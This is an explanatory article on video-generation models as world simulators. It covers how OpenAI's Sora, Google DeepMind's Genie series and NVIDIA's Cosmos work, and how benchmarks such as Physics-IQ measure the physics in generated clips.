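# Video generators as world simulators: Sora, Genie and Cosmos

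## How Sora makes video and why OpenAI called it a world simulator

A video generator is an AI model that produces a short film from a written description, a still picture or an existing clip. Sora, which the American company OpenAI presented on 15 February 2024, could make clips up to a minute long. The accompanying technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), called scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". The idea is that a large enough network, trained on enough video, will have to learn how things fall, break and pass behind one another in order to continue scenes convincingly. People could eventually use it to predict what would happen in the physical world as well as to make realistic video.

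Two other families of models are based on the same idea. Google DeepMind's Genie generates scenes that a person can move around in, and the chip maker NVIDIA builds Cosmos for robots and vehicles. Unlike Sora, both respond to actions.

That difference goes back to the older term "world model", which means a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions taken in it. In *World Models* (2018), which OpenAI cites among Sora's predecessors, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, and another to predict the next list from the current one and the player's action. They could then train a small controller on those predictions and use it in the real game.

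A generator that only continues a scene produces one plausible sequel. If the scene shows a cup near the edge of a table, the cup might stay put, somebody might pick it up, or a cat might knock it off. However lifelike that sequel is, a robot can't use it to compare possible actions. A model that also takes actions as input predicts something narrower, such as what happens if a hand pushes the cup two centimetres to the left. That question has a right answer, and a robot can use it. The robot can try ten pushes inside the model, then physically make the one that left the cup standing.

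Sora continues scenes when given text, images or video, and OpenAI described no input for actions. The company said that scaling up generators of this kind could produce "world simulators", systems that reproduce how the physical world or a digital one behaves.

### From pixels to tokens

Raw video is far too large for the network at Sora's core. Ten seconds at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 704 pixels contain about 649 million colour values. OpenAI therefore first trained a compression network that turns video into a latent, a much smaller array of numbers, and the generator works with these latents. A decoder, trained alongside the compression network, turns latents back into pixels. The network compresses video in both time and space, so one position in the latent represents a small area of the picture over several frames.

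Sora then divides the latent into spacetime patches, small blocks that each cover part of the picture over a short time. Each patch is a token, one item in the sequence that a transformer processes. Transformers are the networks behind ChatGPT and other language models, where the tokens are fragments of text. Their central operation, attention, updates each token using the others, with learned weights for how much each one counts.

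Patches let OpenAI train Sora on images and videos at their native size, because a still image is a video with one frame and a tall phone clip is a grid of a different shape. Earlier systems typically cropped or trimmed videos to a standard format, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels. A comparison model that OpenAI trained on square crops sometimes produced videos with the subject half outside the frame.

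The number of tokens a clip needs depends on how much the model compresses the video. OpenAI never published Sora's compression ratios, but NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's own generator compresses video 4-fold in time and 32-fold in both width and height. At those ratios, a ten-second clip of 240 frames at 1280 by 704 pixels shrinks to 60 time steps, each a grid of 40 columns and 22 rows.

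60 × 40 × 22 = 52,800 tokens

Each token represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, or 12,288 colour values. If every token attends to every other, one attention operation involves about 2.8 billion pairs. A minute of video at the same resolution would have 316,800 tokens and 36 times as many pairs, and the network repeats the operation in every layer at every step of generation. This makes long, sharp video expensive to generate.

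### Learning to remove noise

Sora is a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise. During training the network receives noisy patches, together with a text description, and learns to predict the clean patches that OpenAI started from. The company gave no equation. The usual way of writing the noising step in recent models, which may differ from Sora's own, is this:

z_σ = (1 − σ) z_0 + σ ε

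Here z_0 is the latent of a real training video, and ε (epsilon) is an array of the same size filled with random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network receives z_σ, a mixture of the two. The noise level σ (sigma) sets the mixture, which ranges from the clean latent at σ = 0 to pure noise at σ = 1.

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.8 and the noise for that position is −0.4. At σ = 0.25 the network sees 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, which is still fairly close. At σ = 0.75 it sees −0.1, and nobody could recover 0.8 from that number alone. The network has to lean on neighbouring patches, on other moments in the clip and on the caption. Training repeats this exercise over and over: mix a clip with noise, let the network guess the original, measure the error, adjust the weights to shrink it. (Many models, including *Cosmos 3*, predict the direction between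 video and noise instead of the clean latent. Given z_σ and σ, either quantity yields the other by simple algebra.)

Any physics Sora has must come from this training. OpenAI stressed that it had built in no explicit assumptions about objects or three-dimensional space. A network that has learned how balls usually fall will guess a half-erased ball better than one that hasn't, so the training rewards learning regularities of motion, but only as far as they help to match recorded footage. Mass and force affect the training only through their effect on the picture.

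To make a new clip, Sora fills a grid of the desired size with random patches and removes the noise over many steps. At each step the network estimates the clean latent, and the program moves the noisy patches a little towards that estimate. The early estimates are vague, roughly an average of all the videos that would fit the prompt, and they sharpen as the noise falls. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

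Sora can do this for all the frames of a clip together. On its launch page, *Sora*, OpenAI said this foresight of many frames keeps a subject the same when it goes out of view for a while. It also makes the process different from an ordinary simulation, which calculates each moment from the one before. OpenAI showed three clips that Sora had extended backwards from the same segment, so they begin differently but end the same way. That may suit a film editor, but someone who wants to know what follows from a push four seconds into a clip needs the calculation to run forwards. With Sora, they could only start a new generation from that point and describe the push in words.

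OpenAI trained a model to describe videos in great detail and used it to caption Sora's whole training set, a technique it had introduced with its image generator DALL·E 3. When a user typed a short prompt, a GPT language model expanded it into a long caption for Sora. OpenAI found that detailed captions made the videos follow the text more closely and improved their overall quality.

Detailed captions also make it harder to tell what Sora has learned. If a clip shows a sensible chain of events, the language model that wrote out the scene may have supplied part of that chain. A detailed caption can also describe how the clip ends, which gives Sora an outcome that a simulator would have to work out.

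### The evidence for the word "simulator"

OpenAI based its case on four abilities that it called emergent, meaning they appeared as training grew, without anyone designing them in. One is 3D consistency, in which people and scenery shift as they would in real space when the camera moves and turns. Another is object permanence, which means that people and things persist while something blocks them or after they leave the frame. OpenAI wrote that Sora managed this "often, though not always".

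The other two concern change. Sora could "sometimes" show actions that leave lasting marks, such as a painter adding strokes that stay on the canvas or a man leaving a visible bite in a burger. It could also simulate the video game Minecraft when a prompt mentioned it by name, rendering the game's world and controlling the player at the same time. I think many readers at the time found the Minecraft clips the most striking of the set.

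 Sora invents the player's moves as well as their consequences, so nobody outside the model gets to press a key.

OpenAI acknowledged that Sora got the physics of many basic interactions wrong, such as glass shattering. It also reported that food did not always change correctly when somebody ate it, long clips lost coherence, and objects appeared from nowhere. On the launch page, OpenAI added that a person might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark, and that the model could mix up left and right or lose track of a prescribed camera path. DeepLearning.AI's *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* pointed out a flaw in one of the showcase clips, in which two pirate ships fight in a cup. The camera moves until the cup's rim is out of the frame, and the rim then rises out of the waves.

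The bitten burger and the intact cookie are in effect the same test with opposite results. OpenAI gave no success rates, so nobody outside the company could tell which result was typical. It described its evaluation as qualitative and said it was withholding model and implementation details. The report includes no parameter count, figure for computing power, or quantitative test of physics, and it does not identify the training videos.

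The claim that "scaling leads to simulators" is therefore a long extrapolation from these examples. OpenAI compared samples from successive stages of training, with the random seeds and inputs held fixed, and picture quality improved markedly as computing power rose. To project a trend in physics, one would need to measure physical accuracy at several scales, such as how far a dropped ball strays from its correct path in a small, a medium and a large model, and whether the error approaches zero or levels off. The report has no such measurements. It also has no comparison showing that smaller models lacked the four abilities, which one would want before accepting OpenAI's description of them as "purely phenomena of scale".

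The lack of information about Sora's training data weakens the inference further. If the training set held thousands of clips of people biting burgers, Sora could produce a bite mark by drawing on similar clips, and the skill might not carry over to an unfamiliar object. If it held very few, Sora's burger clip would be much better evidence of a general ability.

OpenAI had some grounds for its bet. Language models had gained broad abilities from training on internet-scale text, and OpenAI cited that precedent. It also hedged its claim with the phrase "promising path". But in February 2024, readers had only a hypothesis and a set of well-chosen examples.

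### Sora 2 and the end of Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. In the release post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company compared the original Sora to GPT-1, its first and quite limited GPT language model, and Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the generation that powered the first ChatGPT. It said Sora 2 could generate gymnastics routines, as well as backflips on a paddleboard with realistic buoyancy and rigidity.

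OpenAI's best example for Sora 2 was a missed basketball shot. OpenAI called earlier generators "overoptimistic" because if the prompt called for a basket and the player missed, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway. In Sora 2, it rebounds off the backboard. This is a better example than most of those from 2024 because the outcome the prompt asks for differs from the one physics would produce. OpenAI said a useful simulator has to "model failure, not just success".

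OpenAI also suggested that many of Sora 2's remaining mistakes look like mistakes by the person in the scene, whom the model implicitly represents. This is hard to check from the finished video. A gymnast may stumble because the model represents a gymnast who makes mistakes, or because it failed to track the position of her legs.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the accompanying safety document, listed "more accurate physics" among the advances. In the release post, OpenAI called the model "still imperfect" at obeying physical laws and repeated its claim that further scaling on video would bring it closer to simulating reality. Like the 2024 report, the post gave no physics score.

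Sora did not last long enough as a product to test that forecast. OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the service was using a great deal of scarce computing power, and downloads of the app had dropped 45 percent by January. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion, but the deal fell through before any money changed hands. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora and co-author of the 2023 paper on diffusion transformers that Sora's design draws on, announced his departure on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the date when outside developers' software would lose access.

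Another company may yet revive Sora. Peebles has founded a start-up for film-makers with the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. In October 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let the start-up adapt and sell Sora in return for shares. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the network, according to an account of that report in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

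When OpenAI announced the closure in March, it kept the research aim, telling Axios that the Sora team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics". By November it had disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers elsewhere in the company. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports the company's explanation that its researchers had expected at the start of the year to make progress in robotics by building on models such as Sora, but then found that they could apply general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, to robots directly. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the decision is weak evidence about what a larger Sora could have learned. It does show that by late 2026 the company no longer considered video generation its best route to building robots.

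## How Genie and Cosmos let people and robots act inside generated video

A robot can practise inside generated video only if the generator accepts actions and works forwards in time. NVIDIA put this into a formula in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), the paper that introduced its Cosmos models:

x̂_{t+1} = W(x_{0:t}, c_t)

Here x_{0:t} is the video up to the present moment t, and c_t is a "perturbation", anything that acts on the world at that moment. The model W uses both to predict x̂_{t+1}, what the camera will see next. To look further ahead, a program adds the prediction to the video and runs W again with the next perturbation. Researchers call this method autoregressive generation and the resulting sequence a rollout.

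W needs the past video because a single frame leaves out part of the state, the facts about a scene that determine what happens next. One frame of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling, but two frames in a row do. W may need more than two frames to account for a cup hidden behind a box, because it has evidence of the cup only if the past video includes frames from before the box hid it.

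The perturbation c_t can be a robot's action, a random disturbance or a written description of a change. Because a caption counts as c_t, the definition is broad enough to include Sora, which could continue a clip from a caption. For a robot, it matters how precisely c_t specifies the action. "The arm pushes the cup off the table" already includes the result, whereas the model must predict the result if it is given only a list of joint movements for the next tenth of a second.

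### Genie: from guessed actions to live worlds

Most video comes with no record of actions. Footage of a platform game shows the character jump, but not which button the player pressed. In *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (2024), Jake Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the first Genie model to infer the actions from the footage.

During training, one network received the frames so far and the next frame, and encoded the change as one of eight codes. Another network reconstructed the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so the first network learned to use them for what the earlier frames didn't already reveal. In a platform game, that is mostly what the player did, such as running right or jumping. A person playing the finished model picked one of the eight codes at each step, and the model generated a frame to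 match. The codes had no names, so players had to try them to learn what each one did.

The weakness of this method is that a code stands for a visible change, whatever caused it. A character may fly upwards because the player pressed jump or because it landed on a spring, and the footage can look much the same.

The first Genie made only 2D worlds. Genie 2 generates 3D scenes from a single picture and takes keyboard and mouse input. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion model that produces one latent frame at a time, using the earlier latent frames and the current key press. In training, a causal mask stops the network from using later frames to predict earlier ones. Sora, which removes noise from all the frames of a clip together, has no such restriction.

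DeepMind also strengthened the effect of the keys with a technique called classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, the network makes one prediction with the action (p_a) and one without it (p), and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor w:

guided prediction = p + w (p_a − p)

If a number in the latent comes out as 0.50 without the key press and 0.60 with it, then w = 3 gives 0.80. This makes the character follow key presses more reliably, but it also means engineers partly choose how strongly the scene reacts. That is fine in a game but less so in a model that should predict how far a real cup slides.

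Genie 2 can continue the same starting frame differently for different key presses, which gives a robot the comparison it needs to choose between actions. It didn't always respond sensibly. In one clip DeepMind published, a ghost appears in a garden while the player presses nothing, and in another, a character does parkour instead of snowboarding. Worlds could last up to a minute, though most examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated*, the 360p picture often broke down well before the limit. The published clips came from the full model. Real-time play required a distilled version, a faster model trained to imitate the full one, which produced worse pictures.

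Genie 3 was the first in the family to combine live play with high resolution. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report 24 frames a second at 720p, with a visual memory that reaches back about a minute. Those figures set a tight budget:

1,000 milliseconds ÷ 24 = about 42 milliseconds per frame

60 seconds × 24 = 1,440 frames to refer back to

DeepMind has not published how Genie 3 compresses video. If it used the compression ratios in *Cosmos 3*, each new group of four frames would add 880 tokens, and a single attention operation relating them to the previous minute of video would involve about 279 million pairs of tokens. The model would have to generate six groups a second. Grouping frames reduces computation but delays the response to a key press, which might have to wait up to a sixth of a second for the next group.

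The memory matters because players look away from things and then look back. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) described another playable model that generated a brand new world whenever he looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground. Frames that show only sky contain no information about the street below. In one of DeepMind's Genie 3 clips, by contrast, the trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view. Genie 3 does this without building a 3D model of the place. It relies only on earlier frames, so anything that left the picture more than a minute ago can probably change.

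Genie 3 also accepts written "world events", such as a change in the weather or a new character. These widen what can happen in a scene, but an agent inside it can't necessarily cause them. DeepMind listed agents' narrow range of actions as one of the model's limitations.

### SIMA's trials

DeepMind has tested these worlds with SIMA, an AI agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. In a Genie 2 world with a red door and a blue door, the researchers told SIMA to open one and then the other. SIMA supplied keyboard and mouse inputs, and Genie 2 generated what followed. The researchers also sent SIMA behind the house to see whether Genie 2 would generate a consistent scene there. In Genie 3 worlds, SIMA pursued longer tasks by sending navigation commands.

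Genie 3 received SIMA's actions but not its goal. This is a sound design because a generator that isn't given the goal can't change the scene to fulfil it, as older generators did in OpenAI's example of a missed basketball shot. But the trials are demonstrations, and DeepMind didn't report how often SIMA succeeded or whether practice in a generated world made it better anywhere else. The trials also can't show whether Genie would simulate a real door correctly, because there is no fact about whether an invented door is locked.

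### What Gemini adds to Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists native audio, advanced physics and steering by Gemini, Google's family of general AI models. On 18 November, Google opened Genie 4 to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

According to Google DeepMind's web page *Genie 4*, the model uses Gemini Omni to base the look and behaviour of its scenes on the real world, while other Gemini models interpret prompts and plan events as the scene changes. One of these is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which plans and guides events in real time, according to *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. The article gives the example of a kitchen fire, in which the stove catches fire, smoke appears, the sprinklers come on and people react. A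 generator working frame by frame may lose track of this sequence, which a language model can supply.

This probably makes for better scenes, but as with Sora's expanded captions, the language model may be responsible for the sensible chain of events. The same problem is more serious in DeepMind's robotics demonstration. Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while rendering the scene. The generator is therefore given the robot's intended next step, which DeepMind withheld from it in the SIMA trials. To find out whether the robot's gripper would slip, one would have to give the generator only the movements.

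DeepMind lists similar limits for Genie 4 and Genie 3. Objects and visual details can drift, more noticeably in longer sessions, after several complicated edits or as the player moves through a scene. Sound and complex interactions between several independent agents remain research problems, and the model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

Reports differ on how long a Genie 4 world lasts. 虎嗅网, citing The Verge, gives a maximum of two coherent minutes, twice the length of Genie 3's trial version. DeepMind's page lists "around a minute" of continuous interaction, which is the safer figure to plan around. The longer figure may refer to the longest coherent scene and the shorter one to a normal session. DeepMind claimed "a few minutes" for Genie 3 in 2025, so the new model's gains in realism and sound have not brought longer sessions.

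### Cosmos: a general model for others to adapt

NVIDIA designed Cosmos for what it calls physical AI, systems such as robots and self-driving cars that sense the world and act on it. These systems need recordings that pair observations with actions. Collecting the recordings is slow, and it can be dangerous because an untrained robot may break things. To address this, NVIDIA offers a world foundation model, a general world model that developers fine-tune for a particular machine or task.

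For the 2025 platform, NVIDIA gathered about 20 million hours of raw video and cut it down to about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds. Even at 60 seconds each, the clips would total less than 1.7 million hours, so NVIDIA kept at most about 8 percent of the footage. It split the videos at each change of shot, because a model trained on clips that jump between scenes would learn false physics, such as that a kitchen can turn into a savanna. It then filtered out clips of little use and removed near-duplicates.

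NVIDIA published its target mix of training video for Cosmos, which OpenAI did not do for Sora. The mix included 20 percent natural phenomena, 16 percent hands handling objects, 16 percent navigation through spaces and 11 percent driving.

Pre-training on these clips produced models that continue a video from past frames and a text prompt. NVIDIA built both diffusion models and autoregressive ones, which predict a video as a sequence of whole-number tokens, much as a language model predicts text. Post-training then adapted the models with much smaller datasets. A version fine-tuned on camera positions let people move around in a scene, and another fine-tuned on robot videos paired with actions predicts what a robot's camera will see after a given movement.

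The paper proposes several uses for such a model. Developers could test a robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions, before trying it on hardware. They could also train the policy inside the model, or let the robot simulate several action sequences and then carry out the best one. NVIDIA acknowledged that the paper "does not include empirical results" for any of these uses, and that the model's accuracy limits how well a robot can plan with it.

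### Actions as tokens in Cosmos 3

Earlier Cosmos releases used separate models for generating scenes, understanding them and rendering them under tight control, according to an NVIDIA developer post. Cosmos 3, released in June 2026, combines these models in one network. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens, including nearly a billion images, 400 million real and synthetic videos, and action data from humans and robots.

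A car has a steering wheel and a robot arm has joints, so their raw commands have little in common. *Cosmos 3* gets round this by describing actions as movements in space. A pose T is an object's position and orientation, and the movement between two moments is the relative change:

ΔT_t = T_{t−1}^{−1} T_t

Three numbers give the shift in position and six give the rotation. A car or a camera needs only this one movement. A robot can add the movement of its hand and a value for how far the gripper is open. For each kind of body k, the model has a separate learned matrix W_in^(k) and offset b_in^(k), which turn the list of numbers x into a token z:

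z = W_in^(k) x + b_in^(k)

The rest of the network is shared, so what it learns from human hands can in principle help with robot grippers.

NVIDIA computes these movements from the poses before and after, and calls them pseudo-actions. This avoids the details of each robot's motors, but it changes what the model has to predict. Suppose a controller orders an arm to move five centimetres and a heavy box stops it after one. The pseudo-action computed from the recording is one centimetre. The input already reflects the box's effect, so the model only has to predict what the scene looks like after the arm has moved that far. If a developer feeds in intended movements instead, the model also has to predict whether something will stop the arm, which this training covers less well.

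The network has two parts with separate weights. An autoregressive part interprets language and images and produces text one token at a time, while a diffusion part generates video, sound and actions. Every layer's attention operation combines tokens from both parts, so the generated video can depend on how the model interprets an instruction.

The arrangement also lets one model do several jobs, depending on which tokens it receives clean and which it must denoise. Given clean actions, it predicts the video. This is called forward dynamics, and it is the W in the 2025 formula. Given clean video, it can infer the actions, much as the first Genie did with its eight codes. It can also generate both together, which lets it serve as a robot's policy.

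NVIDIA compared Cosmos 3 with Ctrl-World, an open model specialised for forward dynamics with robots. After post-training, the larger Cosmos 3 model, Super, scored 26.0 and the smaller Nano 25.5, against 23.0 for Ctrl-World. So a general model, once adapted, can beat a specialist at following a robot's actions. The overview reporting these scores gives no unit, and they don't show whether the predicted gripper was off by a millimetre or a centimetre. Super's half-point lead over Nano also gives little support to the hope that scale alone will close the gap to a simulator.

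### Why rollouts drift

Parker-Holder and Fruchter call frame-by-frame generation a harder technical problem than generating an entire video, because inaccuracies accumulate. A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. Let e_t be the error in an object's position after t frames. Each frame multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new error δ:

e_{t+1} = a e_t + δ

A δ of a tenth of a pixel is too small for anyone to notice. If a = 0.9, the model corrects some of its earlier error each frame, and the total levels off at one pixel. If a = 1, errors in the same direction add up, and after a minute at 24 frames a second the object is 144 pixels out of place. If a = 1.01, the error exceeds the width of a 1280-pixel picture after about 20 seconds. Long-run behaviour depends far more on whether the model damps its errors than on how good any single frame looks.

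Ordinary training does little to keep a below 1. The network learns to continue real footage, but in a rollout it has to continue its own. If it generates a mug with a slightly bent handle, it has to predict the next frame from that mug, which the training videos never contained, and the prediction gets worse. Sora can still adjust the middle of a clip to fit its end, but an interactive model can't revise a frame the player has already seen.

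Drift also comes from missing state, which higher picture quality wouldn't fix. Once an object has left the picture and the frames showing it have dropped out of the model's memory, the model has no record of where the object was and has to generate a new position.

One remedy is to train the model on its own output, so that it learns to recover from its typical mistakes. NVIDIA did this for four interactive versions of Cosmos 3, all built on the 16-billion-parameter Nano. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) introduced them on 5 November. *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes four stages of post-training that turned a model that generates whole clips into one that generates short pieces in order. The new models make each piece in four denoising steps. The robot's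 policy then receives that piece as its next observation and chooses another action, which the model uses to generate the next piece.

### Two ways to simulate a robot

Two of the November models, Sim-Transfer and Sim-Bimanual, divide the work between physics simulation and rendering in opposite ways. O'Shei (2026) explains the difference in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*.

With Sim-Transfer, a conventional physics engine calculates the motion. People have programmed this engine with the laws of mechanics and the shape, mass and friction of each object. It works out which objects touch and passes a depth map and the objects' outlines to the network, which turns them into video that looks like real camera footage. If a robot pushes a mug behind a box, the engine still stores the mug's position, however long it stays hidden. When the mug reappears, the network may give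 it the wrong colour, but the engine still determines its position.

Sim-Bimanual uses no engine and predicts camera frames directly from a two-armed robot's 59 joint values. Whether the mug slides, tips or stays put depends on what the network has learned, and the mug's position exists only in the network's history of frames. But developers don't have to build the scene by hand, which helps with objects that are hard to model in an engine, such as a crumpled towel. A network trained on enough footage of towels might predict their movement better than an engine with badly chosen settings.

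O'Shei, a developer who works on AI and robotics, considers the engine-based design far more reliable for checking a robot's policy. His reasoning fits what is known about drift, but he offers no measured comparison. The engine-based design provides little evidence for OpenAI's 2024 hypothesis, since even a convincing Sim-Transfer video gets its mechanics from the engine. Only Sim-Bimanual tests how well the network itself models motion.

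Sim-Bimanual is also faster than Sim-Transfer. With PyTorchKR, it generates 48.1 frames a second at 640 by 352 pixels on a single GB300, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. That is above the video's rate of 30. Sim-Transfer reached 15.85 on one GB200, an older chip. The driving model Sim-Auto runs in real time on one GB200 if it simulates a single camera, but a car with seven cameras and a laser scanner needs 16 of the chips and reaches only 16.7 frames a second.

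Sim-Auto sacrifices some quality for speed. It did worse than Transfer-Auto, the slower model it derives from, on measures of picture quality, video quality and laser-scanner data. It also fell below a previous-generation baseline on video quality and on agreement between cameras. Poor agreement between cameras is the more worrying problem for a self-driving car, which may see a pedestrian in one camera and an empty road in the next. NVIDIA's technical report says that separate verification is needed to determine whether the new models are good enough to train and evaluate policies.

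## What tests show about the physics in generated video

A video can look real in every frame and still show something impossible. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Runway Gen 3, a commercial video generator, which was continuing a scene of a burning match being lowered into a glass of water. As soon as the flame touched the water, a candle appeared and the match lit it, though each frame was sharp and realistic. The usual measures of video quality don't check whether one event could physically follow from another, so researchers have to test that separately.

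A team of researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests the physics in generated video. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of toppling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They shot each one twice from three camera angles, which gave 396 videos of eight seconds each. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a caption, and has to produce the next five seconds. Software then marks which pixels change in the real and generated clips, and compares where, when and how much things move. A fourth measure compares the two clips pixel by pixel. Two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so a score of 100 means that the generated clip is as close to the first take as the second take is.

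VideoPoet scored 29.5, the highest of the eight model versions tested. Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, but its clips looked the most real. When the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips, it identified Sora's in 55.6 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50. For Runway Gen 3, the next most realistic, it was right 74.8 percent of the time. The researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores across the eight versions, although eight is too few to rule one out.

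Sora's score of 10.0 probably understates how well it reproduces physical motion. Its clips often cut to another view, even though the prompt asked for a static camera. Suppose a falling ball's path covers 5 percent of the picture. If the camera moves and every pixel changes, the real and generated areas of movement overlap by only 5 percent, even if the ball falls correctly. Motamed and colleagues acknowledged this problem and expected Sora to score much higher if it kept the camera still.

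*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 and 12.7 on the same test in April 2026. Better prompts reduced unwanted camera movement and roughly doubled the score to 25.3, though rewording a prompt can't teach the model any mechanics.

Two of the original benchmark's authors advised on this audit, which also found other faults. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. After the auditors corrected these faults and gave each video equal weight, the ranking of six newer models changed. Wan 2.2, an open model, fell from first to third, and Nano, the smaller Cosmos 3 model, rose from fifth to fourth with a score of 29.1. By June 2026 the highest score on the original benchmark was 62.6, about twice VideoPoet's, though some of that gain may come from steadier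 cameras.

### Measuring the law instead of the match

Physics-IQ compares each clip with one particular recording, so a ball that obeys the laws of physics but bounces in a slightly different direction loses points. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) instead tests whether the events in a clip fit a physical law. It has 40 tasks in nine areas, from collisions to soap bubbles, each with a starting picture and a prompt that describes how the experiment proceeds. Eight models each made four clips per task, 1,280 in all. Tracking software followed the objects, and a separate program for each task calculated quantities such as angles, periods and water levels.

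One task is a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at the height it started from. If v is its launch speed, θ the launch angle and g the acceleration due to gravity, then its greatest height H and its range R are:

H = v² sin²θ / 2g

R = 2v² sinθ cosθ / g

H/R = tanθ / 4

At 45 degrees tanθ is 1, so the ball should rise to a quarter of its range. Speed and gravity have both cancelled out. The scale of the picture cancels too, because H and R are lengths in the same image, and it makes no difference whether a pixel represents a millimetre or a metre. (Perspective doesn't cancel, so the prompts ask for a side view.)

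Suppose a generated ball rises 120 pixels over a range of 400. The ratio is 0.30 and the error is 0.05. The program converts an error e into a mark between 0 and 1 with a scale a, which is 0.10 for this task:

mark = 1 / (1 + e/a) = 1 / (1 + 0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.67

The clip loses a third of the mark because its arc matches a throw at about 50 degrees. The ratio alone is an incomplete test, since a ball could trace a perfect arc while speeding up and slowing down at random. A second mark therefore depends on steady horizontal speed, constant downward acceleration and a good fit to a parabola. A ball falling under the Moon's gravity would still pass both tests, because they are designed to work without knowing the scale. *Principia* (2026) uses a similar approach with more than 500 real scenes, each with two objects whose motions must be related in a certain way.

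The average of a task's marks, times 100, is the physics score P. A vision-language model also gives each clip a consistency score C, for whether the objects and events remain identifiable. The overall score S combines them:

S = 0.15C + 0.85P, if C is at least 80

S = 0.15C, if C is below 80

If the imaginary throw got 0.67 on both marks and 100 for consistency, it would score about 72. Among the eight models tested on this task, MiniMax-H3 had the best average, 39, and the mean across all models was about 18.

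Over the whole exam, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super was third:

| Model | Consistency (C) | Physics (P) | Overall (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 98.25 | 51.11 | 57.76 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 91.06 | 49.12 | 54.89 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 90.07 | 35.44 | 42.46 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 69.44 | 37.52 | 37.79 |
| Wan2.2 | 75.91 | 33.11 | 35.66 |
| LingBot-Video | 77.66 | 25.84 | 32.25 |
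| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 75.16 | 28.25 | 31.97 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 50.00 | 17.81 | 18.81 |

Cosmos3-Super ranks third because of the consistency rule. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan fine-tuned on video reasoning tasks, has a higher physics score, but more of its clips failed the check. Sora, Genie and Google's video generator Veo were not among the eight models, so the exam gives no direct evidence about them.

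Of the areas of physics tested, the models did best on liquids at rest and floating objects, with a mean score of about 68, and worst on melting and freezing, with about 20. The higher mean overstates how well they did. In one task, liquid in a U-shaped tube should settle at the same level in both arms, and all eight models scored between 93 and 99. But the error is measured against the full height of the picture, so a clip in which one level stayed a tenth of the picture's height above the other would still score about 96. Scores from different tasks therefore aren't comparable, and the ranking of the areas depends partly on how leniently each task is scored.

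The worst result was for a block of floating ice with a stone frozen inside, where all eight models scored zero for physics. While the ice floats, the stone displaces its own weight in water. Once the ice melts and the stone sinks, it displaces only its own volume, which is less water, so the level should drop. Most of the clips also failed the consistency check, and the program gives zero when it can't measure a change in level. The zeros therefore show that the models couldn't produce a usable version of the experiment, a broader failure than getting the water level wrong.

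Free fall is more revealing because every clip passed the consistency check. A ball dropped from rest should cover distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 over three equal periods. All the models produced a falling ball, but their mean overall score was only 26.61, and 15 of those points can come from consistency alone. A casual viewer might well miss this sort of error in the ball's motion.

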